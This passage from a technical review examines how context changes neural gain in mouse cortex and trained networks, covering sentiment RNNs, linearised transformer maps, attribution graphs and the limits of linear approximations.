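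During the task, neurons in parietal cortex responded more strongly to the sounds and less strongly to the flashes than during passive listening. Both effects appeared in excitatory neurons and in two types of inhibitory neuron. Activity before the stimulus partly predicted both effects. When that activity was closer to its typical state during the task, the response to the sound tended to be larger (correlation 0.16) and the response to the flash smaller (−0.17).

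These measurements show a change in response, which need not be a change in gain. For sounds, Bassi and colleagues calculated an index from the activity before and after the stimulus:

(after − before) / (after + before)

A neuron whose activity rises from 1 to 3 has an index of 0.5. If context raises both values by 1, the index falls to 0.33, even though the sound still adds 2. A larger response could also come from stronger input or weaker inhibition by other neurons. Measuring gain would require delivering the same small change in input to a neuron in each context and comparing how much its activity changes.

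Gain does appear in the network model that Bassi and colleagues built to explain their results, because each model neuron's response curve becomes steeper as its activity rises. A context input moves some sound-responsive neurons to a steeper part of the curve, and their stronger responses then inhibit the neurons that respond to the flash. The model reproduced the filtering only when the context input did not reach the flash-responsive neurons. An additive input could therefore produce this pattern through gain, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did. The flash was also never relevant, so the mice did not have to switch between the two signals.

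In *Contextual gating of whisker-evoked responses by frontal cortex supports flexible decision making* (2026), Ghaderi, Crochet and Petersen used a cue that could change on every trial. A tone signalled whether a mouse should lick when something touched its whisker one second later. The mice licked on 78% of trials when the touch followed the "go" tone and on 13% when it followed the "no-go" tone. The researchers used light to activate inhibitory neurons, silencing one cortical region at a time during the tone, the delay or the touch.

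Only one region, the whisker-related secondary motor cortex, mattered strongly in all three periods. Silencing it reduced the probability of licking on "go" trials by 33%, 45% and 48%, respectively. In recordings of 10,294 neurons from five regions, the secondary motor cortex also appeared to be the first to combine the tone with the touch, and its activity predicted licking within 30 milliseconds of the touch.

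This is causal evidence about where the brain uses context, but it doesn't show that context changes gain there, because a network can do the task by adding two signals and applying a threshold. The mouse should lick only if it gets both the "go" tone and the touch. Silencing also had little effect on the other types of trial, and it did not make mice lick after the "no-go" tone, as it might have if the region mainly blocked unwanted touch signals.

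*Single-Cell Perturbations Reveal Selective Modulation of Causal Connectivity During Decision-Making* (Ioffe, Thiberge and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the push that Soldado-Magraner and colleagues proposed. The researchers used light to activate one neuron at a time in the mouse retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, and measured how other neurons responded. They did this both while the mice had no task and during a task in which the mice ran down a virtual corridor and turned towards the side on which they had seen more towers.

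The effect of one neuron on another was tiny, so the researchers averaged over many pairs that were 100 to 250 micrometres apart. Without the task, the average effect was close to zero. About 1.8 seconds into a run, around the time the mice were forming a decision, it was 0.026 or 0.037 standard deviations of the responding neurons' activity higher, depending on which way the mouse was about to turn. The difference disappeared by the time the mouse turned. Synapses probably don't change and recover this quickly, so the same connections seem to transmit activity differently at different stages of the task.

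A gain-modulated network would behave like this, because each unit the signal passes through scales it by that unit's gain. Ioffe and colleagues also compared how strongly the stimulated neurons themselves responded to the light, which is closer to measuring gain than anything in the other experiments. They found no change on average and attribute the altered effects to connectivity rather than excitability. But they stimulated only excitatory neurons, so the gains of inhibitory neurons between them could still have changed. The average could also stay the same if a context raised the gain of some neurons and lowered that of others, as the cue does in the two-unit networks that solve continuous XOR.

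## Language models and other trained language networks

Most of the obstacles that limit work on animals do not apply to a trained language network, because the analyst knows every weight, can compute every gain and can change any internal state. But the context is harder to identify in text than in the two-stream task, where a separate cue supplies it, because the words that set the context arrive in the same stream as the words they affect.

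### How "not" changes the next word

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied this problem in 2020 in recurrent networks, which transformers have since largely replaced in language processing. Their main network, a GRU, read Yelp reviews one word at a time and classified each review as positive or negative. It kept a running total along a line attractor, and words such as "awesome" and "awful" moved the state in opposite directions. The network did more than add up words, however. When they shuffled the words of each review, accuracy fell by about 4%, to near the level of a bag-of-words model, which gives every word a fixed weight and sums the weights.

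To isolate the missing part, they trained a network to report the running total of word values in a toy language. Ordinary words had values from −2 to 2, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the signs of the next four. The two modifiers pushed the network's state off the line, rather than along it, into a region where the network responded differently to the words that followed. The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and four after "not".

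In the linearised network, this shows up as a change in the input Jacobian, the matrix that converts the next word into a change of state. Let h* be a state on the line, h_mod the state just after the modifier, x the next word and w the readout weights. The modifier changes the next word's effect on the output by

wᵀ[J_inp(h_mod) − J_inp(h*)]x

In the toy language, the linear prediction of a word's effect averaged about 92% of the full network's response. Each modifier had a single matrix that applied to every word that could follow it.

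There was no list of modifiers for real reviews, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input Jacobian. Most words barely changed it. The largest changes came from expected words such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also from "worst", "two" and "zero". "Zero" makes sense in reviews that award "zero stars".

The formula gives the immediate effect on the prediction because it uses the readout w rather than the selection vector s, which differs from w in this network. A word's effect on the output was large at first and settled at its lasting value after about 50 more tokens (words or other units of text), so the last words of a review carried extra weight.

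### The modifier subspace and its removal

Two directions, both perpendicular to the line attractor, accounted for 96.2% of the variance in the states that modifiers produced, with intensifiers on one side and negators on the other. The displacement caused by modifiers faded with average time constants of 2.6 tokens along one direction and 4.3 along the other. After ten tokens, about 2% would remain along the first and 10% along the second, so the effect lasts for roughly ten tokens, not the "tens of tokens" mentioned in the paper.

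A short formula describes how the input Jacobian changes within this subspace:

J_inp(h_mod) ≈ J_inp(h*) + a₁A₁ + a₂A₂ + …

Each A is a fixed matrix, and each coefficient a measures how far the modifier has pushed the state in one direction. One such term captured 83% of the variation in the Jacobian across modifiers, two captured 96%, and three 98%. This is close to the structure of a linear network with shared gains, where each context mixes a few fixed matrices in different proportions. But here the proportions change with every word as the state returns to the line, so no single linear network describes "text after *not*".

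Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested whether the network needed the subspace, defined here by three directions, by removing that part of the state at every step. The network still added up positive and negative words, but "not" and "extremely" lost their effect, and accuracy on the test reviews fell about as much as it had when the words were shuffled. Removing three random directions made almost no difference. This is good causal evidence because the intervention disabled one function and left the other intact.

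The subspace also explained why the trained network's starting state lay so far from the line. That state acted like an intensifier, giving the opening words extra weight. Moving it out of the plane led to 68 fewer correct answers on the test set (0.17%), whereas removing a random plane led to no loss.

As a further check, they added modifiers to the bag-of-words model:

| Model | Accuracy on Yelp | Accuracy on IMDB |
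|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| With modifiers that rescale the usual word weights | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| With modifiers that have their own word weights | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| With added weights for the beginning and end as well | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |

On Yelp, the fullest model recovered about 90% of the GRU's advantage over the bag of words. On the IMDB film reviews, it recovered about 60% of the advantage of the LSTM, the best network there. Separate word weights improved performance, which means that "not" does more than multiply every word's usual weight by the same number.

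A plain recurrent network, the kind that has a diagonal gain matrix, did not learn to use modifiers. It scored 92.96% on Yelp, below the bag-of-words model, and had no clear modifier subspace. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that such networks are hard to train on this task, since in theory they could use the same mechanism.

### Intent detection

In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) applied the fixed-point approach to a task with several possible answers. They trained recurrent networks to recognise a user's intent from a sentence. One dataset, SNIPS, has seven intents with nearly equal numbers of sentences. The other, ATIS, consists of questions about air travel, and one of its 26 intents accounts for almost 74% of the sentences.

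Each sentence traces a path through the network's state space. On SNIPS, the paths ended in separate outer regions, one per intent, in directions that matched the readout weights. In networks with 20 hidden units, four dimensions were enough to explain 95% of the variance for GRUs and plain networks, and five for LSTMs. That is fewer than the six expected for seven intents from earlier work on text classification, which had found that a network with N classes uses N − 1 dimensions.

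A network needs six dimensions to keep an independent running score for each of seven classes, but it can separate them with fewer. Seven clusters spaced around a circle take up two dimensions, and a linear readout with one vector pointing at each cluster can tell them apart. The lower count is therefore consistent with a network that moves towards an answer without tracking all the alternatives, although directions with little variance could still affect the readout.

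The number and type of fixed points also depended on network size and the kind of recurrent unit, so Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues found no arrangement common to all their networks. On ATIS, the clusters for rare intents were degraded. Errors on these intents may occur because their sentences don't form a separate cluster or because the cluster doesn't line up with the readout. Neither dataset includes a cue that switches the task, so these results concern how a network organises its answers, not how a context changes its gains.

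### The prompt as context

Most large language models today are transformers, which process a whole prompt and predict the next token. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. The signal passes through the layers once per prediction, so there is no fixed point to find.

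There is usually no separate cue either. The whole prompt determines how the model treats each part of the prompt. But most of the nonlinear operations are products in which one factor depends on the input and the other is linear in it. If the analyst runs the model on a prompt, records the nonlinear factors and then treats them as constants, what remains is linear:

| Operation | Value that the analyst freezes | Part that stays linear |
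|---|---|---|
| Attention | How much each position draws from each earlier one | The information that moves between positions |
| Normalisation | The number that divides each vector to control its size | The vector |
| Gated unit | The gate | The signal that the gate multiplies |

For example, if one position puts 70% of its attention on one token and 30% on another, the frozen attention block computes 0.7Vx₁ + 0.3Vx₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the tokens' vectors and V is a fixed weight matrix. The real block would also recompute the percentages if either token changed. Similarly, doubling a vector leaves the output of a real normalisation step unchanged, but doubles the output of a frozen one.

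### One gated layer

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, gives the equations for SwiGLU, the gated layer in the Llama 3 models. With output weights V, now for the layer as a whole, it computes

y = V[Swish(Wx) ⊗ Zx]

where ⊗ multiplies two lists entry by entry and Swish(a) = a/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). To freeze the gates at a particular input x*, put the numbers Swish(Wx*) on the diagonal of a matrix D. The layer then becomes

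y = VDZx

This has the form of a gain-modulated linear network, with fixed weights on either side of a diagonal matrix D. But in a gain-modulated network a context sets D while the evidence varies freely, whereas here x both sets D and is the signal that D scales.

In a layer with two input numbers, for example, the gate might depend only on x₁ and the signal only on x₂, so that y = Swish(x₁)x₂. At the input (1, 2), the gate is 0.73 and the output is 1.46. Three linear descriptions of this layer are easy to confuse.

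The Jacobian contains the slopes of the output with respect to each input, 1.86 and 0.73. It approximates the effect of small changes to the input, but multiplying it by the input gives 1.86 × 1 + 0.73 × 2, or about 3.32, which is not the network's output.

The frozen-gate map is (0, 0.73), and multiplying it by the input gives exactly 1.46. But the map shows no effect of x₁, because x₁ affects the output only by setting the gate.

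A context-wide map must hold for every input that can occur in a context. If x₁ is the context and stays at 1, then y = 0.73x₂ whatever x₂ is, so in this case the frozen-gate map is also a context-wide map. The table compares the predictions:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Real output | Frozen-gate map | Jacobian, added to the output at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| (1, 5) | 3.66 | 3.66 | 3.66 |
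| (1.1, 2) | 1.65 | 1.46 | 1.65 |
| (−1, 2) | −0.54 | 1.46 | −2.25 |

The frozen-gate map works for any change in x₂ but fails for every change in x₁. The Jacobian works for a small change in x₁ but greatly overestimates the effect of a large one.

In a real SwiGLU layer, W and Z act on the same vector, so almost any change in the signal also changes the gates. The simplest such layer, y = Swish(x)x, multiplies its input by 0.73 at x = 1 and by 1.76 at x = 2, so no single multiplier fits both inputs.

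Rectifiers are an exception. Arcadia Science (2025) points out that in a network of rectifiers and linear layers without biases, the ordinary Jacobian reproduces the output exactly. A rectifier's slope equals the ratio of its output to its input (both are 0 or 1), so the frozen gate and the gain are the same number. The map also stays valid for all inputs that leave the same units switched on. With Swish, the two numbers differ, sometimes in sign. At an input of −2, the ratio is 0.12 but the slope is −0.09, so a map that freezes the ratio predicts that a small change in the input will move the output in the wrong direction.

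### Reproducing a whole model on one prompt

Golden froze all these factors at once in several open models and computed the remaining linear map, which he calls the detached Jacobian. It has one matrix for each input token, and the model's final output vector is the sum

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + J_k x_k

In Llama 3.2 3B, each of these matrices is 3,072 by 3,072. The published version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³ for models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the same embeddings gave a result far from the output.

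Such a small error confirms that the software froze the right factors. It doesn't mean that these models are almost linear, because the algebra guarantees an exact match for any network built from products of this kind without added constants. The exact map also isn't unique. In the two-number layer, we could freeze x₂ and the S-shaped part of Swish and leave x₁ free. The map would then be (1.46, 0), which also gives 1.46 at the input (1, 2). The whole output comes from x₁ in this map but from x₂ in the other, so we can't use an exact match to determine which input mattered.

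Golden states that the map holds at only one point and must be recomputed for every prompt. He argues that this matters less for language models, because their inputs are separate tokens and there is little reason to explore the space between them. But because tokens are separate, even the smallest edit to a prompt replaces one embedding with another, a finite jump that can change the attention patterns and gates throughout the model. An analyst therefore can't use the map for a prompt that says "innocent" to find out what would happen if it said "guilty" instead.

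The maps do have some structure. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest output directions in Llama 3.2 3B corresponded to plausible next words such as "most" and "first", and the strongest input directions corresponded to words in the prompt such as "bridge" and "Marin". Golden also measured stable rank, which is the same quantity as Zhang and colleagues' effective dimension and equals 1 when a matrix responds to only one input direction. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B.

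Golden concludes that the models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. The numbers support this for each prompt separately, but the dominant direction can differ between prompts, so the maps can together span a large space even if each has rank near 1. The frozen map also excludes the computation that set the model's gates, which may need more dimensions.

In a pilot experiment, Golden took the map for "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer, applied it to the embeddings of unrelated prompts, and mixed the result into the model's normal activity. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco", so the map carries information that the rest of the model can use. This is not evidence of a context-wide map, because a map can steer any text towards one topic without predicting how the model would have processed that text. To get such evidence,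 one would have to compute the map on one question and check its predictions on other questions with the same instruction.

### Local replacement models

Anthropic's attribution graphs freeze less of the model and replace more of it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wanted to follow a model's computation through interpretable parts. Individual MLP units are rarely interpretable, because many of them respond to several unrelated things, so the team trained a substitute for the MLPs called a cross-layer transcoder. It has millions of units, called features, and only a small number are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

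The researchers trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and reproduced the MLP outputs with a normalised error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised error of 21.7%.

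Replacing the research model's MLPs with the transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged on 50% of test prompts. These were fairly hard prompts, which the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, in which they also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values and add the transcoder's errors back as constants. This model's output exactly matches the original model's on that prompt.

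As with Golden's maps, the exact match is built in, because the error constants make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, without explaining it. When the team gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost everything on the scrambled words was error, and they could not trace the source of the refusal.

The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's threshold, below which its output is zero. A feature's total input is a sum of contributions, each equal to an earlier feature's activity times the strength of the frozen path between the two features. An attribution graph maps these contributions, keeping only those that matter most for the output.

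The graph for 36 + 59 in Haiku has separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit. When the team reversed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. The graph also contains intermediate features that respond to particular pairs, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why a model needs these features with the same argument that rules out a linear solution to XOR. If a feature only added up its inputs, its combined input from 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would equal its combined input from 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that responded to both of the first two sums would therefore also respond to at least one of the others, so it could not represent "the sum is 5".

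### Testing the replacement

The local replacement model matches the original model on the original prompt by construction, so only interventions can show whether the two work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence predicted by the graph was 0.72.

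They also disturbed both models in the same way and compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical), and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew with each further layer. The directions remained partly correct, but the sizes of the effects could be badly wrong. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation factors cause this. That is plausible, because real normalisation would shrink a vector that had grown, while the frozen version lets it keep growing.

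Two aspects of these tests make them easier to pass. The direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to match the graph, because both calculations use the same weights, so only the indirect effects test the graph. The researchers also froze the original model's attention patterns during the interventions, so the tests don't measure how a disturbance would have changed attention. In many experiments, switching a feature off was not enough to change the answer, and they had to set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They suspect that such interventions capture only part of a mechanism, even when the graph describes it correctly.

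The tests support using a graph to suggest which features matter and the direction of their effects, especially over a few layers, but not to calculate what the model would do after a large change. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a software library for building such graphs and intervening on their features, tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### What frozen attention leaves out

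In some prompts, the frozen part of the computation is what explains the model's prediction. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because it attends to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. With the attention pattern frozen, the graph for Haiku shows information going from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but not why the model attended to that word.

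The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph attributes the answer "B" to features that respond to the letter B in the list of options. It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that knowledge affected the answer by directing attention to option B. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in cases like these.

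The two-number layer has the same gap. Its frozen-gate map attributes none of the output to x₁, although x₁ set the gate and a different value could have reversed the output. In the two-stream task, such a map would show that the motion signal reached the output and the colour signal did not, but it would not show that the cue caused this. To include the cue's effect, an analyst can change the cue and recompute the gates, or use an ordinary Jacobian, which accounts for how small input changes affect the gates.

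### Weights that hold across prompts

A gain-modulated network uses the same weights in every context. Transcoders are similar in that the direct path between two features through the residual stream has a fixed strength, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight. On each prompt, the path contributes this weight times the activity of the first feature. Paths through attention also depend on the attention pattern, so their strength varies with the prompt.

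The virtual weights alone proved hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost all of them are connected. This includes pairs that are never active together, and the weights between them have no effect on the model's normal behaviour. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant share connected features that never occurred together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

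The connections became much easier to interpret when the team looked only at features active on two-digit additions. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features, and most of the connections between them made sense. Features for the two numbers fed features for particular pairs of digits, which fed features for the sum. Because these connections apply across 10,000 additions and not just one prompt, they come closer to describing a whole context than any single attribution graph does. They still don't form one linear map, because each addition activates a different set of features.

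## Where the linear approximation fails

A linear network derived at an operating point is accurate when the inputs are small enough, but the task determines their size. The error comes from curvature in the units' input-output functions. A network that switches by context must have this curvature, because without it the cue couldn't change a unit's gain.

### The term that the approximation leaves out

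Let x₀ be a unit's activation halfway between two contexts. The context drive a is what the current context adds to x₀, positive in one context and negative in the other. The stimulus drive v is what the evidence adds. To second order, the unit's activity is

g(x₀ + a + v) ≈ g(x₀) + g′(x₀)(a + v) + g″(x₀)(a²/2 + av + v²/2)

Here g′ is the gain and g″ is the curvature, the rate at which the gain changes with activation. The term a²/2 shifts the activity by the same amount for every stimulus. The product av is useful because it makes the effect of the evidence depend on the context. The term v²/2 is unwanted because it is the same for +v and −v, so it shifts the activity in the same direction whichever answer the evidence favours.

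Both terms have the same coefficient, so the ratio of the unwanted term to the useful one is v/(2a), regardless of the unit's curvature. To keep this ratio below a tenth, the stimulus drive must be less than a fifth of the context drive.

A tanh unit with an input of 1 has a gain of 0.42, so the linear approximation gives a change in activity of ±0.42 when the input changes by ±1. The actual change is 0.20 for a step of +1 and −0.76 for a step of −1.

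The two-unit accumulator from earlier sections shows this effect in a whole network. Its tanh units have activations of 0 and 0.88 in context A and 0.88 and 0 in context B, so x₀ is 0.44 and a is 0.44 or −0.44. A pulse of evidence raises the first unit's activation and lowers the second's. In context A, the linear network predicts that both activations will then settle higher by a third of the pulse. The table compares this prediction with the tanh network's response one step after the pulse.

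| Size of pulse | Linear prediction | Tanh network, positive pulse | Tanh network, negative pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±0.033 | 0.031 | −0.035 |
| 0.5 | ±0.167 | 0.079 | −0.192 |
| 0.88 | ±0.294 | 0 | −0.314 |
| 1 | ±0.333 | −0.042 | −0.343 |

A positive pulse of 0.88 (2a) swaps the two units' activations, which leaves their sum unchanged, so the network accumulates nothing. A larger positive pulse moves the sum in the wrong direction, so strong evidence for either answer pushes the network toward the same answer.

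*Approximating smooth functions by deep neural networks with sigmoid activation function* (2020) gives a bound on the error of using one curved unit as a linear one. The bound grows with the square of the input range and with the curve's largest curvature, divided by the gain at the operating point. Dividing by the gain makes the bound especially large for units that the context has almost switched off, because their gain is small. At an activation of 2, a tanh unit's gain is 0.07, so under the linear approximation a step of −1 lowers its activity by 0.07, but the actual drop is 0.20. A linear analysis can therefore understate how much irrelevant evidence gets through.

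A second pair of units can cancel the unwanted v² term. This pair has the same context drives as the first but receives the evidence with the sign reversed. Subtracting its activity from that of the first pair cancels the v² terms, which are the same in both pairs, and adds up the av terms, which have opposite signs. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) uses this arrangement to show that four units can approximate a product as closely as required if the inputs are small enough. The output weights must grow with the square of the reduction in the inputs, so inputs ten times smaller need output weights a hundred times larger, which also amplify any noise in the units a hundredfold. *Neural Approximation by Function Composition* (2026) feeds the same four signed combinations into a four-unit layer and repeats the layer to refine the product.

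In the accumulator, cancellation would leave half the difference between the table's last two columns, which is 0.033, 0.136 and 0.150 for pulses of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The signs would be right, but the largest pulse would still have less than half its predicted effect because the cubic term remains. Rectifiers have no such error until an input is large enough to switch a unit on or off.

### Several operating points within a context

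Even for tiny pulses, the linear network depends on the state around which the network is linearised. In context A, the two-unit accumulator has a second fixed point, at activations of about −1.33 and −0.45. The gains there are about 0.24 and 0.82, compared with 1 and 0.5 at the first. A small positive pulse lowers both activations, as it would at the usual operating point of context B, and its effect fades by about 30% per step. The cue and the weights are the same at both fixed points, so an analyst who found only the second one would get the sign of context A's computation wrong.

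A network that must end in one of two choices needs two separate stable states with a boundary between them. A single linear system cannot provide these, because if two states are fixed points of a linear system, so is every state on the straight line through them. The analyst can use a different linear system near each fixed point, but then needs a rule for choosing between the systems, usually to pick the one whose fixed point is nearest.

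In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa and colleagues replace the collection of linear systems with one small nonlinear model. They applied this to the 100-unit network that Mante and colleagues had trained on the two-stream task. With the evidence held constant, they found an unstable fixed point between two stable ones, one for each choice. A single variable η describes the position along the curve that connects them, and a polynomial of degree five gives its rate of change:

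dη/dt = a₁η + a₂η² + … + a₅η⁵

This model reproduced the full network's trajectories with a mean error of about 0.03. Relevant evidence changed the choice by moving the unstable point along the curve to the other side of the starting state. At one strength of evidence, the input pushed the state along the curve towards the wrong choice, but the network still chose correctly.

Marraffa and colleagues conclude that the input's direction alone doesn't determine the choice. This doesn't refute the selection vector, because in the linear theory too, an input's immediate effect along the line poorly predicts its lasting effect. Their model describes the approach to a choice, which a single linear system cannot. But it has no gain matrix, so an analyst can't use it to identify which units the context made more sensitive.

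### Slow points and neutral directions

The usual justification for linearising around a fixed point is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which guarantees that the nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear version near that point. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) point out that the theorem applies only to hyperbolic fixed points, where small displacements grow or shrink in every direction. Displacements along a line attractor do neither, so the theorem doesn't cover the structure that studies of evidence accumulation most often look for. Smith and colleagues add that this hasn't seemed to cause major problems in practice.

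The linear approximation fails in the two-unit accumulator. The linearised network has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so it would hold any stored value for ever, whether positive or negative. In the tanh network, curvature changes a stored value d by about −0.24d² per step. A value of +0.1 falls to half in about 40 steps, while a value of −0.1 doubles in about 24 steps and keeps moving until the state reaches the second fixed point.

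Some analyses of slow points also leave out the constant drift term. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) collects about 1,000 slow points for each of two memory periods, keeps the 100 slowest, and uses only the Jacobian to describe small displacements around each one. Choosing the slowest points doesn't guarantee that any of them is slow enough for the drift to be negligible. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) instead requires q to be below 10⁻⁸, which limits the speed to roughly 0.0001 per step.

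Even a slow drift can matter over a trial. In a direction with an eigenvalue of 1, a drift of 0.001 per step adds up to 0.1 over 100 steps. If a typical pulse moves the state by 0.05, the omitted drift is as large as the effect of two pulses. The safest remedy is to keep the drift in the equation as a constant term and compare its total over a trial with the effect of the evidence.

A line attractor can still approximately describe a network whose state drifts slowly. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) gives conditions under which a surface of slow drift lies close to a true continuous attractor, such as a line attractor. Positions on the surface must correspond smoothly to the remembered values, the drift must be bounded, and the surface must persist under noise in both the state and the dynamics. A change to the dynamics no larger than the drift would then make the surface an exact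 attractor. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports maximum speeds of about 0.001 to 0.0001 on such a surface in trained networks. These networks behave almost like exact attractors over short trials, but the result doesn't extend to arbitrarily long memories.

### The switch between contexts

When the cue changes, the state moves from one context's operating point to the other's, and neither linear network is guaranteed to be accurate between those points.

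Suppose the two-unit accumulator is at its operating point for context A, (0, 0.88), when the cue for context B arrives. The tanh network moves to the new operating point, (0.88, 0), in a single step and stores nothing. In the linear network for context B, the old operating point is a displacement of (−0.88, 0.88) from the new one. The linear network predicts that this displacement will permanently raise both activations by 0.29, almost as much as the 0.33 it predicts for a full pulse of evidence.

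The simplest remedy is to restrict the analysis to evidence that arrives after the network has settled. If the task allows evidence during the switch, the analyst can linearise around a trajectory instead of a point. This means running the network with the cue but no evidence, computing the Jacobian J(t) at every step, and using it to follow small displacements from that run. If w is the readout and T is the time of the answer, a vector p(t) takes the place of the selection vector:

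p(t)ᵀ = p(t+1)ᵀJ(t), with p(T) = w

The vector p(t) is calculated backwards from the end of the trial. A pulse that displaces the state by i at time t changes the answer by p(t)·i. In a network that stays at a point on a line attractor, p(t) approaches a multiple of s for pulses long before the answer. During a switch, both p(t) and the gain matrix can change from step to step. The description is still linear in the evidence, but it needs a separate linear map for each moment and assumes that the displacements stay small.

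### Small errors that accumulate

A linear network can predict the next state well and still fail over a whole trial. Suppose it makes the same small error ε at every step. In a direction with eigenvalue 0.5, old errors fade and the total never exceeds 2ε. Along a line attractor, the eigenvalue is 1, so the network preserves errors as well as evidence, and the total error reaches 100ε after 100 steps.

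The error measure can hide this. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* divides the one-step error by the length of the whole state. If the state has length 10 and a pulse moves it by 0.1, a 1% error is as large as the pulse's effect.

Smith and colleagues reduce the accumulated error by training a network and its linear description together. The second system, a Jacobian switching linear dynamical system, has its own state z, which follows

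z(t) = e + J_rec(e)(z(t−1) − e) + J_inp(e)(u(t) − u*)

The system linearises the recurrent network around an expansion point e. A small auxiliary network computes e from the previous state, so researchers don't need to search for fixed points afterwards or guess which one applies. In the reference input u*, the context cue is on and the evidence is zero. Both Jacobians come from the recurrent network's own weights, so the linear systems at different expansion points share one set of parameters.

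Training penalises the task errors of both systems, the distance between their states, and any movement of the recurrent network at e. In the context-dependent task, Smith and colleagues gave each task error a weight of 1, the distance between the states 10, and movement at e 100.

That task required a network of 128 units to output the running total of one of two noisy streams over 25 steps. Smith and colleagues compared the new method with standard linearisation around the nearest fixed or slow point of a normally trained network. For each method they trained ten networks from different starting weights and measured the average distance between the linear prediction and the network's state, divided by the length of that state. The new method had a substantially smaller error, even though it ran through whole trials without correction. They gave standard linearisation the true state before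 each prediction because its trajectories diverged otherwise.

But the comparison involves different networks, and joint training had pushed one group towards solutions that are easy to linearise. This seems to have changed little in the context-dependent task, since both groups had one line attractor per context with a leading eigenvalue of 1. In the three-digit memory task, normally trained networks used stable points and saddles, whereas jointly trained networks used eight points with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. When Smith and colleagues started joint training from the weights of a normally trained network, this new arrangement replaced the stable points and saddles. The method is therefore a good way to obtain a network that linear systems describe well, but it can replace the mechanism an analyst wants to explain.

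### Tasks that are nonlinear within a context

When a task requires a nonlinear step within a context, a smaller input or a better operating point won't make the linear approximation accurate. *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* (Brenner and Koppe, 2025) measures how much nonlinearity a task needs by training recurrent networks in which P of the M units are rectifiers and the rest are linear. Each rectifier is either on or off, so the network can switch between at most 2ᴾ linear systems. Recording which rectifiers are on at each step shows which system applies.

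In one task, a cue at the start of the trial determines whether the network must report the sign of the total evidence or the opposite sign. This is continuous XOR applied to a running total, followed by a threshold. Networks without rectifiers stayed at 50% accuracy however many linear units they had, while networks with one linear unit and one rectifier reached up to 96%. In a successful two-unit network, the rectifier was on throughout one context and mostly off in the other, so the network nearly used one linear map per context.

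The results for networks of 50 units show how the need for nonlinearity varies:

| Task | No rectifiers | 3 rectifiers | 50 rectifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the sign of the evidence or its opposite (accuracy) | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Add two marked numbers in a long sequence (mean squared error) | 0.15 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |
| Repeat eight symbols after 200 steps (accuracy) | 58% | 92% | 39% |

In the addition task, each number comes with a marker that indicates whether to include it in the sum. The marker acts as a context that can change at every step, but a single linear map for the whole sequence would give each position a fixed weight. Brenner and Koppe prove that this prevents a linear recurrent network from solving the task. Their network with two rectifiers stayed in one linear region for most of the sequence and entered another only when a marked number arrived.

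The numbers in the table depend on training as well as on the task. In the last row, a network of 50 rectifiers did worse than one with three because its training was unstable, not because the task required fewer. The smallest P that works is sufficient for this architecture and training method, but it doesn't show how an already trained network of tanh units solves the task. Brenner and Koppe found that in networks with many rectifiers, training often moved some of them so far from the threshold that they hardly ever switched. This suggests that training can produce nearly linear behaviour without being explicitly designed to.

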